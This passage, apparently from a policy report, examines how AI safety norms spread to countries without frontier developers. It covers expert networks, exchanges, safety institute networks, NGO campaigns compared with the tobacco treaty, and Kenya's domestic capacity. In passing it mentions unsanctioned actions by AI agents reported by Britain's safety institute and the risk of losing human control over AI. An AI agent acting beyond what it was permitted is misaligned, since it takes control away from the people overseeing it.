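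Haas's 1989 study, *Do Regimes Matter?*, found that governments became firm supporters of the plan and adopted stronger measures at home where ecologists and marine scientists connected with it gained posts in environmental agencies, as in Algeria and Egypt. Governments that had appointed fewer of these scientists did less. All of them faced the same sea, agreement and UN officials, so none of those can explain the difference.

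A government that appoints ecologists may already care about pollution, which is the selection effect again. Algeria's change of position is the best evidence against this explanation, because its government had opposed the plan before the scientists arrived. Changes in government behaviour don't show whether the Mediterranean became cleaner, and researchers have criticised studies that judge the plan by that behaviour and neglect its effect on the sea.

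### Arms control without a nuclear war

The American strategists who developed nuclear arms control in the 1950s and 1960s had much less evidence than pollution experts, who could sample seawater. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so the strategists reasoned from models and concluded that missile defences could be dangerous. If one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles, and each would have more reason to strike first in a crisis.

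Adler (1992) argues that these ideas gave rise to the regime on anti-ballistic missiles after the American government adopted them as the basis for negotiations with the Soviet Union. The 1972 treaty strictly limited such defences. The case suggests that experts can persuade governments before a catastrophe happens, which is encouraging for people who worry about AI disasters.

This example is a weaker guide to how norms reach states without frontier developers, because the idea spread from one superpower to the other, and both had missiles to limit. A country with no missile programme had no comparable decision to make, just as Peru has no frontier AI laboratory to restrain.

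The wider literature has a related weakness. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that researchers have mostly studied groups of scientists and single cases. Researchers who write a single case study of expert influence tend to choose a case where the experts were influential. Haas and the other contributors tried to compare countries with and without active communities, but only on a handful of issues.

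### What students bring home

Foreign study is easier to count than influence inside a ministry. In *Democracy and Foreign Education* (2009), the economist Antonio Spilimbergo tested whether people educated abroad make their home countries more democratic. The 2006 draft, *Foreign Students and Democracy*, describes the method in detail. He used UNESCO records of where students went between 1950 and 2003, when the number abroad grew from about 50,000 to more than two million. For each country, he calculated the average democracy score of its students' destinations, from 0 for dictatorships to 1 for full democracies, and compared it with democracy at home five years later.

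The number of students abroad made no consistent difference to democracy at home, but how democratic their destinations were did. In the draft's main estimates, which use ratings from the think tank Freedom House, raising the average democracy score of students' destinations from 0 to 1 raised democracy at home by 0.18 to 0.40 after five years. A more realistic rise, from 0.8 to 1 (all students going to full democracies), gives a predicted gain of 0.04 to 0.08. One step on Freedom House's seven-step rating is worth about 0.17, so the gain is between a fifth and a half of a step.

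The result is hard to interpret because students choose where to study. Chilean students began shifting towards more democratic countries in the early 1980s, about five years before the dictatorship ended. Foreign study may have helped to end it, or students may have chosen democracies because they sensed that change was coming. Spilimbergo controlled for fixed differences between countries, such as language and colonial history, and found that democracy at home mostly did not predict students' destinations. But a test based on a country's current level of democracy could easily miss students who anticipate the next change. Studying in a democracy also doesn't guarantee that a student will come to support democracy. Pol Pot, for example, studied engineering in France.

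Many students also stay abroad after they finish. Spilimbergo cites American tax records showing that 51 percent of foreign graduate students who finished in 1994–95 were still paying taxes in the United States in 1999. The share was highest, at 63 percent, in computer science and engineering, the fields closest to AI.

Atkinson (2010), in *Does Soft Power Matter?*, compared student and military exchanges with the United States in about 157 countries from 1980 to 2006, using the fact that officers, unlike most students, have to return home. Atkinson expected officers to have more influence at home because they already belong to the state, and to absorb more while away because they live among Americans in the same profession. Many Chinese students, by contrast, spent their time abroad in a small circle of friends from home.

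Countries that sent officers were about 8 percent more likely to have a good record on freedoms such as speech, movement and political participation. Sending a high rather than a low number of civilian students raised that likelihood by about 2 percent. Neither kind of exchange had a discernible effect on torture, killings or political imprisonment. Atkinson suggests that returning officers and students find it safer to ask for elections than to accuse a ruler of murder. With safety norms too, an official back from a fellowship will probably find it easier to propose a testing guideline than to challenge the police's facial recognition system.

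However, the American government chooses who may attend, and Atkinson notes that it often excludes countries with poor human rights records. Participants would then look better than non-participants even if the courses taught nothing. The exclusion was far from complete, since 57 highly authoritarian countries sent officers at some point. The statistical model also allows each country its own starting level, but assumes that the unmeasured traits behind that level are unrelated to whether the country sends officers. A government that is quietly opening up might both respect human rights more and send officers.

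What people study may matter as well. Mark Nieman and Max Allamong collected the educational histories of leaders of non-OECD countries from 1945 to 2015, and describe the results in *Can You Teach Democracy?* on The Journal of Politics Blog. Leaders who had attended any university were more likely to introduce democratic reforms. Only those who had studied in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand were also more likely to reform the courts, protect human rights and open the economy, and leaders with degrees in economics or law were the most likely to do so. Nieman and Allamong attribute this to broad curricula and less hierarchical teaching. Self-selection could explain part of it, because ambitious young people who are already liberal have good reasons to study subjects like law in these countries.

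### Regulators who work with other regulators

Officials can also learn from foreign colleagues without leaving their jobs. *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence* (Bach and Newman, 2010) studied rules against insider trading (buying or selling shares using information the public does not have) in 116 countries between 1977 and 2006. It looked at regulators' direct ties to a powerful foreign regulator and their membership of the International Organization of Securities Commissions, where regulators exchange good practice.

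Countries with direct ties to powerful regulators were more likely to adopt insider trading rules, while countries in the forum were more likely to enforce the rules once they had them. In the four-step test, powerful partners helped with the text, and membership of a professional club helped with using the powers. This is the most useful finding in this literature for AI, where there are many texts but little enforcement. It also makes sense, since an official with a new power will want to ask somebody how to run an investigation.

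*The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws* (2010) instead attributes adoption and enforcement to competition for investors' money and to electoral systems that expose governments to voters' anger about the economy. Both accounts could be partly right. Regulators' reasons for joining a network also matter, because if keen regulators join and reluctant ones stay away, the network will look more effective than it is. Bach and Newman (2014), in *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation*, look for those reasons in domestic politics.

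### International panels on AI

The International AI Safety Report comes closest to giving governments the kind of shared explanation Haas describes. Britain commissioned it after hosting the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated members of the advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The countries included Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, so the panel extended well beyond the states that host frontier developers. A second edition followed in February 2026.

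The report summarises the evidence and leaves policy to governments. This makes it easier for thirty governments to tolerate one another's experts, but it also means the report gives no advice for a ministry to follow. A nominee could still take the findings home and gain influence there. But the scientists Haas studied held posts in environmental agencies, which membership of an advisory panel does not provide.

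At an event in New Delhi in February 2026, Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's AI programme, said that the report had identified the risks of frontier models but that India also needed tools and benchmarks to measure them, particularly in its own languages (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). He gave this as a reason for supporting a new research network, so the report may have had some effect on Indian policy by leaving a gap that officials wanted to fill.

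The United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly set its terms in August 2025 and appointed its forty members the following February. They prepare an annual summary of the evidence for a dialogue among all member states, so governments that were not invited to the Bletchley Park summit can also discuss the findings. But the members serve in a personal capacity and have no particular duty to brief ministries at home, and governments have had less than a year to respond to anything the panel produces.

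### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is more like the securities regulators' forum, because its members are public bodies that do similar work. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as founding members. If Britain counts as a non-frontier state, only the United States among them has frontier developers. The members run joint tests, such as one led by Singapore that compared models' safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili.

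Australia is a plausible example of network membership changing what a government did. It joined as a founding member without a safety institute and announced one a year later, in November 2025. But it had already promised to create or expand such a body at the Seoul summit in May 2024, before the network existed, and it had domestic reasons to want one. Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore set up their institutes before the network first met, so membership cannot explain those.

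Bach and Newman's result suggests that the network would help with enforcement, but most of its members have no rules to enforce. Securities regulators can investigate and punish people, whereas hardly any safety institute can order a developer to do anything. The network can teach an institute how to find a problem, but the institute must then persuade a company or another ministry to act on it.

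Some scholars think loose networks of this kind are the right form of international cooperation on AI. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, compare them to the internet, which keeps working when one connection fails because there are many others. They think overlapping bodies can respond to new risks faster than a single global agency, and that some duplication is useful because it lets governments see which efforts succeed. However, taking part in many networks is harder for a small ministry, which may have only two officials working on AI, than for a large one, which can send different people to each.

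### The Global South network

The event in New Delhi launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, a responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance (which produces the Index by Adams and colleagues), ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who directs Digital Futures Lab, argued that many countries in the South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. In the meantime, civil society organisations could do part of a safety institute's work, because they see how AI systems behave in clinics and classrooms.

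The network planned five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in a database of incidents
- guidelines for public procurement
- methods of evaluation, including the effects of AI on jobs
- tests of whether AI tools for health information work for doctors

The language work also matters for safety. According to Digital Watch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained that the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking can translate literally from a local language as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that takes the words literally could miss an emergency.

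The procurement project is the most likely to change what a ministry does, because a buyer can demand a test without any new law. But the Indian government helped to create the network. Singh said that his team had discussed the idea with Aneja some months earlier, and the same team was negotiating the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, in which AI companies agreed to share data on usage and to develop multilingual benchmarks. So India is a poor place to look for the network's influence. Better evidence would be a purchasing rule that takes wording from the network's guidelines, in a country whose government had no part in the launch.

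Balaraman Ravindran of the Madras institute warned at the same event that several safety networks were starting at the same time, including in Africa and China and through the UN. He wanted them to coordinate and to focus on problems that need international cooperation.

### Fellowships in AI safety

Fellowships serve a similar purpose in AI to foreign study. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in London, brings people from many countries to work on AI policy for a few months, and the MATS programme in Berkeley and London does the same for technical research on AI safety. Both can give a researcher from Nairobi or Jakarta the training and contacts that Haas thinks are important.

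Judged by Atkinson's findings, the fellowships resemble civilian exchanges more than military ones. Fellows apply on their own, no government holds a post open for them, and the best jobs in the field are mostly in Britain and the United States. Many of the strongest fellows may stay abroad, as a high share of foreign computer scientists stayed in America in the 1990s. A scheme meant to change ministries would do better to take officials on leave from their departments and send them back. It could place them in a safety institute, where they would work beside people who do the same job, much as officers did in the military exchanges.

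Fellows who stay abroad may still advise their home government from London or bring colleagues over. But a ministry is less likely to keep the knowledge if it depends on an adviser in another country than if the adviser is on its staff.

### Do AI experts agree on enough?

AI experts often lack the shared beliefs about a problem's causes that Haas's experts have. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton regard the loss of human control over AI as a serious danger, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has dismissed the idea. The evidence doesn't settle such disputes, partly because developers "still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate", according to a passage of the International AI Safety Report that Kerry and colleagues quote.

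Experts also disagree about what safety covers. In New Delhi, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, counted environmental damage and misinformation as safety issues, while Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained that safety has no clear definition. When experts disagree this much, a minister can follow whichever adviser recommends the cheapest policy and still claim expert support.

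Adler offers a partial reply. The American arms controllers were several factions that shared some common ground against their intellectual and political rivals. They did not need to agree on everything to give the government a usable idea. Similarly, people who worry about AI-designed pathogens and people who worry about misdiagnosed patients can both want tests before release and a duty to report accidents. Both measures appear in AI texts from very different countries, as one would expect if experts agreed on them, but governments copying one another would produce the same pattern.

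The comparison with arms control has limits. The strategists agreed that missile defences encourage the other side to build more missiles, and it followed that the defences should be limited. AI experts agree that somebody should test models, but few national testing rules are binding. Weak political will may explain that as well as expert disagreement does, but experts would give a legislator different answers about what a model must do to pass. Expert networks therefore seem well suited to spreading duties to test and report, but poorly suited, for now, to spreading limits on what developers may build.

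AI experts also depend far more on the companies they study than marine scientists, who could sample the Mediterranean themselves, depended on polluters. Even Britain's institute needs developers to grant it access to frontier models. An expert in a smaller country's health ministry is unlikely to get such access, but can test a chatbot in patients' languages before the ministry buys it and can advise against the purchase.

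## The view that NGO campaigns spread norms

A minister can ignore an adviser who recommends testing AI models, usually without anyone outside the ministry finding out. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) can make a norm harder to ignore by publicising what a government does and getting voters, newspapers or other governments to object. NGOs have little power of their own, so the best-known theory about them explains how they use the power of others.

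### The boomerang

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink set out this theory in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). In their account, when a government won't listen to a local group, the group sends information to NGOs abroad, which publicise the case and lobby their own governments and international organisations. These then put pressure on the first government. Keck and Sikkink call this a boomerang because the demand leaves the country and comes back with more force.

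A government may give in to an NGO campaign because it fears losing aid, trade or reputation. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* gives the example of Human Rights Watch, which publicised disappearances in Argentina in the early 1980s. Activists hope that a government that at first talks about rights only to end its embarrassment will later respect them routinely.

Keck and Sikkink expect campaigns to do best when vulnerable people suffer bodily harm and a short chain of causes links that harm to whoever is responsible. Torture fits this description very well.

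### When shaming works

Murdie and Davis (2012), in *Shaming and Blaming*, tested whether public criticism by human rights organisations improves a government's behaviour. Their data come from Reuters reports from 1992 to 2004 and cover more than 400 organisations and about 130 states. Each entry records who did what to whom, for example that Human Rights Watch made a demand of the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001.

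Criticism by international NGOs made no difference by itself to basic rights such as freedom from torture. It helped when the country also had many human rights organisations, or when other governments, international organisations or prominent individuals joined in. Pressure from these outside parties mattered more than the presence of local organisations. Where it was strong, improvement was likely even in countries with no rights organisations of their own, according to OpenGlobalRights.

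This result suggests that foreign pressure works, as the boomerang model predicts, but that the local group that starts the process is less necessary than the model implies. Selection could explain part of the result, because NGOs choose their targets and foreign governments may join a campaign when they can see that a regime is already weakening.

A campaign's success also depends on what it asks for. Murdie and Peksen (2015), in *Women’s rights INGO shaming and the government respect for women’s rights*, found that shaming tended to improve women's economic and social rights but had no discernible effect on their political rights. They suggest that governments concede the rights that do not threaten their power. Atkinson found a different pattern for exchange programmes, where political participation improved but torture did not decline. In both cases, governments changed some practices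 and kept others. An AI campaign might therefore win a rule against sexual deepfakes more easily than a limit on police facial recognition.

### Activists' networks and the tobacco treaty

Researchers have measured campaigners' influence most closely in tobacco control, because the dates when countries ratified the tobacco treaty are known and activists left records of their contacts. Many activists used GLOBALink, an online forum that ran from 1992 to 2012 and had about 7,000 members.

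Wipfli, Fujimoto and Valente (2010), in *Global tobacco control diffusion*, asked whether a country was more likely to ratify if the countries it was connected to had already done so. They measured this with a quantity called exposure:

exposure = total strength of a state's ties to countries that have ratified ÷ total strength of all its ties

A state with equally strong ties to four others, three of which have ratified, has an exposure of 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. If its tie to the state that hasn't ratified is three times as strong as each of its other ties, its exposure falls to 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. Researchers calculate exposure for each period and check whether it predicts which states ratify next.

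Wipfli and colleagues found that countries with more exposure through GLOBALink were more likely to ratify, after allowing for income. They also counted how many of a country's NGOs belonged to the Framework Convention Alliance, the coalition that campaigned for the treaty. Each step up in that count multiplied the odds of being among the earliest ratifiers by 1.66 (95 percent confidence interval 1.26 to 2.17), which would raise a one-in-four chance to about 36 percent. It multiplied the odds of ratifying early, but not among the very first, by 1.23. Income had a larger effect in both groups, with odds ratios of 2.41 and 1.42.

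In a later study, *Diffusion of innovations theory applied to global tobacco control treaty ratification*, Valente, Dyal and colleagues (2015) treated two countries as connected when their advocates had GLOBALink subscriptions in common. These connections also helped predict when countries ratified the treaty.

A country can ratify the treaty without carrying it out, so Valente, Pitts and colleagues (2019), in *Network influences on policy implementation*, looked at how far countries implemented six of its articles. They compared five kinds of connection between countries and found significant effects on implementation for five of the articles.

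| Measure | Distance | General trade | Tobacco trade | GLOBALink referrals | Shared GLOBALink subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and price | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smoke-free places | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Packaging and labels | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Advertising | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Help with quitting | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Shared subscriptions are the only connection that mattered for all five, which gives some support to the view that activists carry norms across borders. The tax result is surprising because Hiilamo and Glantz found no sign that earlier ratification led to high tobacco taxes. Both findings can be right if finance ministries watch their neighbours and trading partners, perhaps because a large difference in tax encourages smuggling, but give little weight to the treaty. In that case, activists' contacts may explain less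 of the tax result than they appear to in the table.

### Why shared traits can look like influence

These studies share a problem that *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) describes for networks in general. In its example, two friends both jump off a bridge. One may have copied the other, or they may have become friends because they both like taking risks. The second explanation is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties.

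Suppose Norway and New Zealand both have active anti-smoking movements. Their advocates will meet online because they are active, and both governments will ratify early because they face pressure at home. If Norway ratifies a few months before New Zealand, New Zealand's exposure rises just before it ratifies, even if nobody in its government noticed what Norway had done.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that, without strong assumptions, researchers cannot use observational data to separate the two explanations when the shared trait is unmeasured. More data on each country's past behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Researchers would have to measure the trait well enough to account for either the ties or the behaviour. A health ministry's enthusiasm is harder to measure than income, and it could plausibly produce both the GLOBALink subscriptions and the early ratification. The count of Alliance NGOs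 has the same weakness. Valente (2024), in *Contagion and Interpersonal Influence*, accepts that contagion is hard to demonstrate definitively.

### The Framework Convention Alliance

Another kind of evidence comes from accounts of what campaigners did during the treaty talks. NGOs founded the Framework Convention Alliance in 1999. According to Huber and Arendt-Manning (2025), in *WHO FCTC*, it grew to more than 500 organisations from over 100 countries. Its members attended every negotiating session, briefed delegates, published a daily newsletter and unveiled a "tobacco death clock" to get attention. They worked with India, Thailand, Canada, New Zealand, the Pacific and Caribbean islands and the African states against governments of tobacco-producing countries that wanted a weak, non-binding text.

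Governments adopted the treaty in 2003. As the 2004 deadline for signing it approached, campaigners went door to door at countries' UN missions in New York. The Alliance later held workshops in all six World Health Organization regions and gave small grants to support ratification.

Huber was the Alliance's first director, so this account is not neutral. But Gregory Jacob, a member of the American delegation who disagreed with many of the Alliance's positions and so had less reason to exaggerate, wrote that the NGOs "exerted tremendous influence over the course of the negotiations". Huber and Arendt-Manning also credit the Alliance with speeding up ratification and call its work inside countries crucial, though at one point they say only that it may have contributed to how quickly the treaty came into force.

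NGOs can also check compliance by publishing shadow reports, which are their own accounts of whether a country is keeping its promises. The human rights group Alkarama did something similar when it challenged the grade of Qatar's national institution. Shadow reports would be particularly useful for tobacco, because the treaty's official progress figures depend on what governments choose to submit.

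The Alliance was also less independent of governments than the boomerang model suggests. *State Support*, a commentary on global health networks, points out that states funded and directed the World Health Organization in the 1990s to help create the Alliance. The treaty talks could begin only after governments had approved them. Brazil and Thailand, which had already made progress against smoking, saw the treaty as a way to extend their influence. On this account, NGOs were partly a tool of states that wanted the treaty, and those states deserve some of the credit for the NGOs' success.

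Turkey's case looks more like a boomerang. *Understanding political priority development for public health issues in Turkey* describes a national coalition of anti-smoking groups, many of whose members were doctors with foreign contacts. The coalition joined the Alliance and worked with its allies abroad to press the government, and Turkey ratified the treaty in 2004. But one campaigner recalled that it was also an opportunity for politicians, so the government may not have needed much pressure.

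Similar campaigning had different results elsewhere. *Influence of the WHO framework convention on tobacco control on tobacco legislation* compares Cameroon, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Togo. All but Malawi had joined the treaty by the time of the study. The policies that followed depended on leaders' priorities, how strong the tobacco industry was and which strategies each country chose.

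### Who campaigns on AI safety

The most prominent campaign for an AI safety norm is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It calls on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international bans on certain AI behaviours and uses, and to enforce them. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including former presidents of Colombia and Peru.

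Much of this campaign comes from states without frontier AI developers. One lead organiser directs the French Center for AI Safety, and the signatories include Gambia Participates, AI Safety Vietnam, a network of Bangladeshi NGOs and Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights group in Nigeria. Signing takes little effort, though, and does not show that a group lobbies its own government about AI.

The Call is also hard to turn into national law. Its organisers list examples of red lines, such as bans on AI control of nuclear launches and on AI systems that pose as humans, but they endorse none in particular and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This helps keep a broad coalition together, but it gives a legislator in Gambia no text to copy. By contrast, the Paris Principles spread most successfully where their wording was firm, and the tobacco treaty set a minimum size for health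 warnings.

The organisers give the example of a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance, which they say all 193 UNESCO members have already adopted. The members did adopt it, but in a non-binding Recommendation, and Adams and colleagues found that mass biometric surveillance is still widespread.

Encode, a youth organisation that began in the United States, also signed the Call. Its local chapters resemble the members of the tobacco Alliance, which each lobbied their own government. Its best-known legislative work has been in American states. That work could affect people everywhere if it changes how developers behave, but it does not show that a chapter can get a rule passed in a country without a frontier developer.

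Few groups appear to have the money for this work. In a survey by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, only 17 percent of responding groups said they tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated. About a third said they would like to, and lack of resources was one of the main obstacles. Tobacco campaigners also report a lack of money. *Network analysis of global tobacco control collaboration* (Leischow, Okamoto and colleagues, 2017) describes a survey of 169 people linked to a world conference. More than half named weak funding as a barrier, a larger share than named lack of government commitment or industry interference.

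AI campaigners also often lack a way to take part in policymaking. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that 36 of 135 countries (27 percent) have working mechanisms for civil society organisations to take part in AI governance. In the other 99, these groups must rely on informal contacts, the press or allies abroad. Even governments with working mechanisms may consult people without changing anything as a result.

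### What the AI campaigns have achieved

It is hard to find a national law that draws on an AI safety group's submission. Such laws may exist, but proving the link would require the submission, the drafts from before and after it, and some evidence that the drafters had read it.

International statements are easier to find, and several from late 2026 resemble what campaigners had asked for. On 22 September, exactly a year after the Call's launch, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). But governments were reacting to the same models and incidents as the campaigners, so the resemblance may not be due to the campaign. By early December governments had not reached the agreement the Call wanted. In late November the head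 of the United Nations was still asking states to set up safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

Campaigners can claim slightly more influence on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American NGO, co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office and the Red Cross. The institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that ministers there called for talks on a binding treaty to begin in November. On 21 November governments agreed to start developing rules but left open whether they would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Governments had already discussed the subject for 13 years, and six had sponsored the forum,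 so the campaign probably strengthened a position that many states already held, much as the tobacco Alliance did.

The campaigners also want different things. In September 2026 the Call's organisers followed it with AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports a demand to halt frontier AI. By contrast, members of the tobacco Alliance argued in private and then lobbied for one set of measures.

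### Deaths that campaigners can count

By the time of the tobacco treaty, health ministries could estimate how many of their own citizens smoking killed, and a short chain of causes linked those deaths to cigarette companies. Many of the harms that AI safety campaigners fear most, such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control over AI, have not happened. If one did, the developer would probably be in another country, and it would be difficult to say which decision was to blame. AI safety is therefore a poor cause for a campaign by Keck and Sikkink's standard, which favours issues where a short, clear chain of causes links bodily harm to whoever is responsible.

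The boomerang also puts foreign pressure on a group's own government, whereas the party that could make a frontier model safer is usually an American or Chinese company. A Kenyan group worried about such a model might achieve more by giving evidence to legislators in California or Brussels than by lobbying in Nairobi. Foreign pressure on the group's own government may not even favour safety, given the digital clauses in recent American trade agreements.

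Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically possible only after a crisis. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who leads the French Center for AI Safety, replied to this kind of argument when he launched the Call, saying the goal is to prevent irreversible harm, "not to react after a major incident occurs" (quoted in holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). Campaigners can cite nuclear arms control as a precedent and point to the unsanctioned actions by AI agents that Britain's institute reported. Governments that banned tobacco advertising were also acting partly on a forecast, because tobacco deaths come decades after people start smoking.

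Segerie's reply is a good reason to act early, but it does not make governments more likely to do so. The tobacco forecast rested on millions of earlier deaths, while a forecast of an AI catastrophe has no comparable evidence to support it. Smaller AI incidents may help persuade governments, but ministers in unaffected countries can easily treat them as somebody else's problem.

### Groups that put present harms first

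Many civil society groups in non-frontier states think the safety campaigns have their priorities wrong. *The outsized role of African civil society and universities*, by the Global Center on AI Governance, lists gender equality, language, discrimination, children's rights and work among African groups' activities. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, on the first UN dialogue on AI governance, urges states to recognise that AI can deepen existing inequalities. The Global Center complains that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and neglect harm to people. Only 49 of the 135 countries have a framework on misinformation and violence that AI makes easier.

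By Keck and Sikkink's standard, these groups have the more promising cause, because they can name victims, such as a woman whose image somebody faked or a family denied benefits because of an algorithm. But the Global Center finds that African civil society mostly raises awareness and builds skills, and less often holds governments to account. The international summits offer limited help. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* notes that nobody formally monitors the promises governments make there, and that groups outside government and business have had little power over the outcomes.

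The two camps overlap more than a reader would expect from their arguments. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center, signed the Call for red lines, as did Digital Futures Lab, which helped to found the Global South network. The Call's examples include sexual images of children and mass surveillance, which are present harms. A Gambian or Nepali group would find it harder to campaign at home for a moratorium on frontier AI, because its government has no frontier developer to stop.

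A duty to report serious AI incidents would be an easier demand for campaigners to share. It would give today's victims an official record and give campaigners the kind of local figures that tobacco control groups had when talks on the tobacco treaty began.

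## The view that domestic politics and state capacity decide, tested on Kenya

Campaigners in Nairobi can demand a duty to report serious AI incidents, but Kenya's parliament would have to pass the law, and its treasury would have to pay somebody to read the reports. Some scholars think these domestic decisions matter more than any outside channel. They accept that outside channels supply texts, but think what happens to a text depends on who inside the country wants it, who stands to lose from it, and whether the civil service can carry it out.

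Kenya is a good test of this view because almost every channel has reached it. It joined the tobacco treaty, borrowed heavily from European privacy law, went through UNESCO's readiness assessment and helped found the international network of AI safety institutes. In February 2026 a senator published a comprehensive AI bill with a commissioner to enforce it. By December a Senate committee had recommended that the bill not proceed.

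### Copied laws and working offices

In *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997), John Meyer and three fellow sociologists imagined explorers finding an unknown society on a remote island. They predicted that it would soon have a government with the usual ministries and agencies, whatever its people needed, because international organisations and professionals pass on a worldwide model of what a state should look like. The model is much easier to write down than to carry out. A poor country can quickly promise universal schooling but may take decades to build the schools. Meyer and colleagues therefore expected decoupling, a gap between official policy and practice, almost everywhere, often without bad faith.

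Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews argue in *Looking Like a State* (2013) that copying other states' institutions can do harm. They compare some government agencies to harmless snakes that deter predators by looking venomous. An agency with a modern statute and an impressive organisation chart can protect its funding without doing its job. Donors encourage this because they can check an agency's form more easily than its work. The agency may also break down if it takes on a strong agency's full workload too early. An AI regulator with six employees could not audit every high-risk system in a country's hospitals and banks, and firms would soon learn to ignore it.

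*How Ideas Spread* (2004), by the political scientist Amitav Acharya, gives local officials and thinkers a more active part. It compares two foreign ideas that reached the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. Members accepted regular security talks with outside powers, which they fitted to their habit of informal consultation. They rejected a 1998 Thai proposal to let members comment on one another's domestic affairs, because it clashed with their rule against interference. Acharya calls the successful process localisation, in which local leaders select a foreign norm, trim it and attach it to one that people already accept.

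On Acharya's account, a law that differs from its foreign model may be better than an exact copy, because someone thought about what the country needed. But a government can also weaken a law until it has little effect. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to look at which parts the drafters changed and who benefited.

### Privacy laws from the same template

Data protection is the best field for comparing such changes because many countries started from the same European texts. Corning (2024) studied privacy reforms in the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to Zhang's summary of the findings in *The EU's Digital Footprint* (2025), these governments needed privacy rules for their own reasons as their societies moved online, and used the GDPR as a template. Corning argues that the Brussels effect leaves out the local politics and institutions that shape what a country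 adopts and how it applies the law.

Zhang's own comparison of Japan and Singapore supports this. Both are rich Asian economies with close ties to the EU, but European influence on privacy law grew steadily over three decades in Japan and stayed fairly weak in Singapore. Zhang attributes Japan's convergence mainly to continuing contact with European institutions, and Singapore's limited borrowing mainly to economic competition. Both countries faced the same European market, so its size alone cannot explain the difference.

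McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, measured how far the texts themselves have converged. One of their measures, the Jaccard distance, compares the short runs of words in two laws:

distance = 1 − (runs that appear in both laws ÷ runs that appear in either)

The distance between two laws is the share of their distinct runs of text that appear in only one of them. If each law has 1,000 distinct runs and they share 400, there are 1,600 in total and the distance is 1 − 400/1,600 = 0.75, which is also the average for pairs of data protection laws. For comparison, India's 1956 Companies Act is 0.54 from the British act it is known to copy, and two unrelated tax provisions, one American and one German, are 0.93 apart. About 14 percent of the pairs of data protection laws fall below 0.69, McNicholas and Crum's cut-off for similar texts.

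The most similar pairs of privacy laws in their study date from only 3.5 years apart on average, against 38.5 years for a comparison group of ten bills of rights. They conclude that many legislators imitated other countries' laws without waiting to see the results. That is plausible, though 3.5 years is long enough to learn something, and neighbours may have used the same regional model. McNicholas and Crum find that regional groups of similar laws are more common than direct copies of the EU's. For example, Zimbabwe and neighbouring Zambia both had access to the EU's text, but Zimbabwe's law has no counterpart to the EU's duty to assess the privacy impact of risky projects, while Zambia's requires an assessment in three situations.

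### Leicht's advice to middle powers

Limited state capacity is one reason for middle powers to follow Anton Leicht's advice to leave frontier developers alone. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht notes that even the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act. He also argues that regulating foreign technology firms used to work because few politicians paid attention to it, which is no longer true. He warns that countries without a developer will suffer much of the disruption from AI and get few of the gains, and that insisting on technological sovereignty could leave them on a "permanent periphery".

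His argument is especially strong for Kenya. Schwab and colleagues scored their jurisdictions on economic weight, computing infrastructure, diplomacy and other kinds of capacity, and Kenya came last with 3.42, against 8.15 for France. A Kenyan regulator that fined an American developer would also have little to seize if the company refused to pay.

But a state that concentrates on how AI is used still needs capacity. A ministry can demand a developer's test results as a buyer, and reading them may take fewer staff than inspecting the chatbots in hundreds of clinics. Schwab and colleagues also think that middle powers can build the practical machinery around international rules even if they cannot write treaties that constrain frontier companies.

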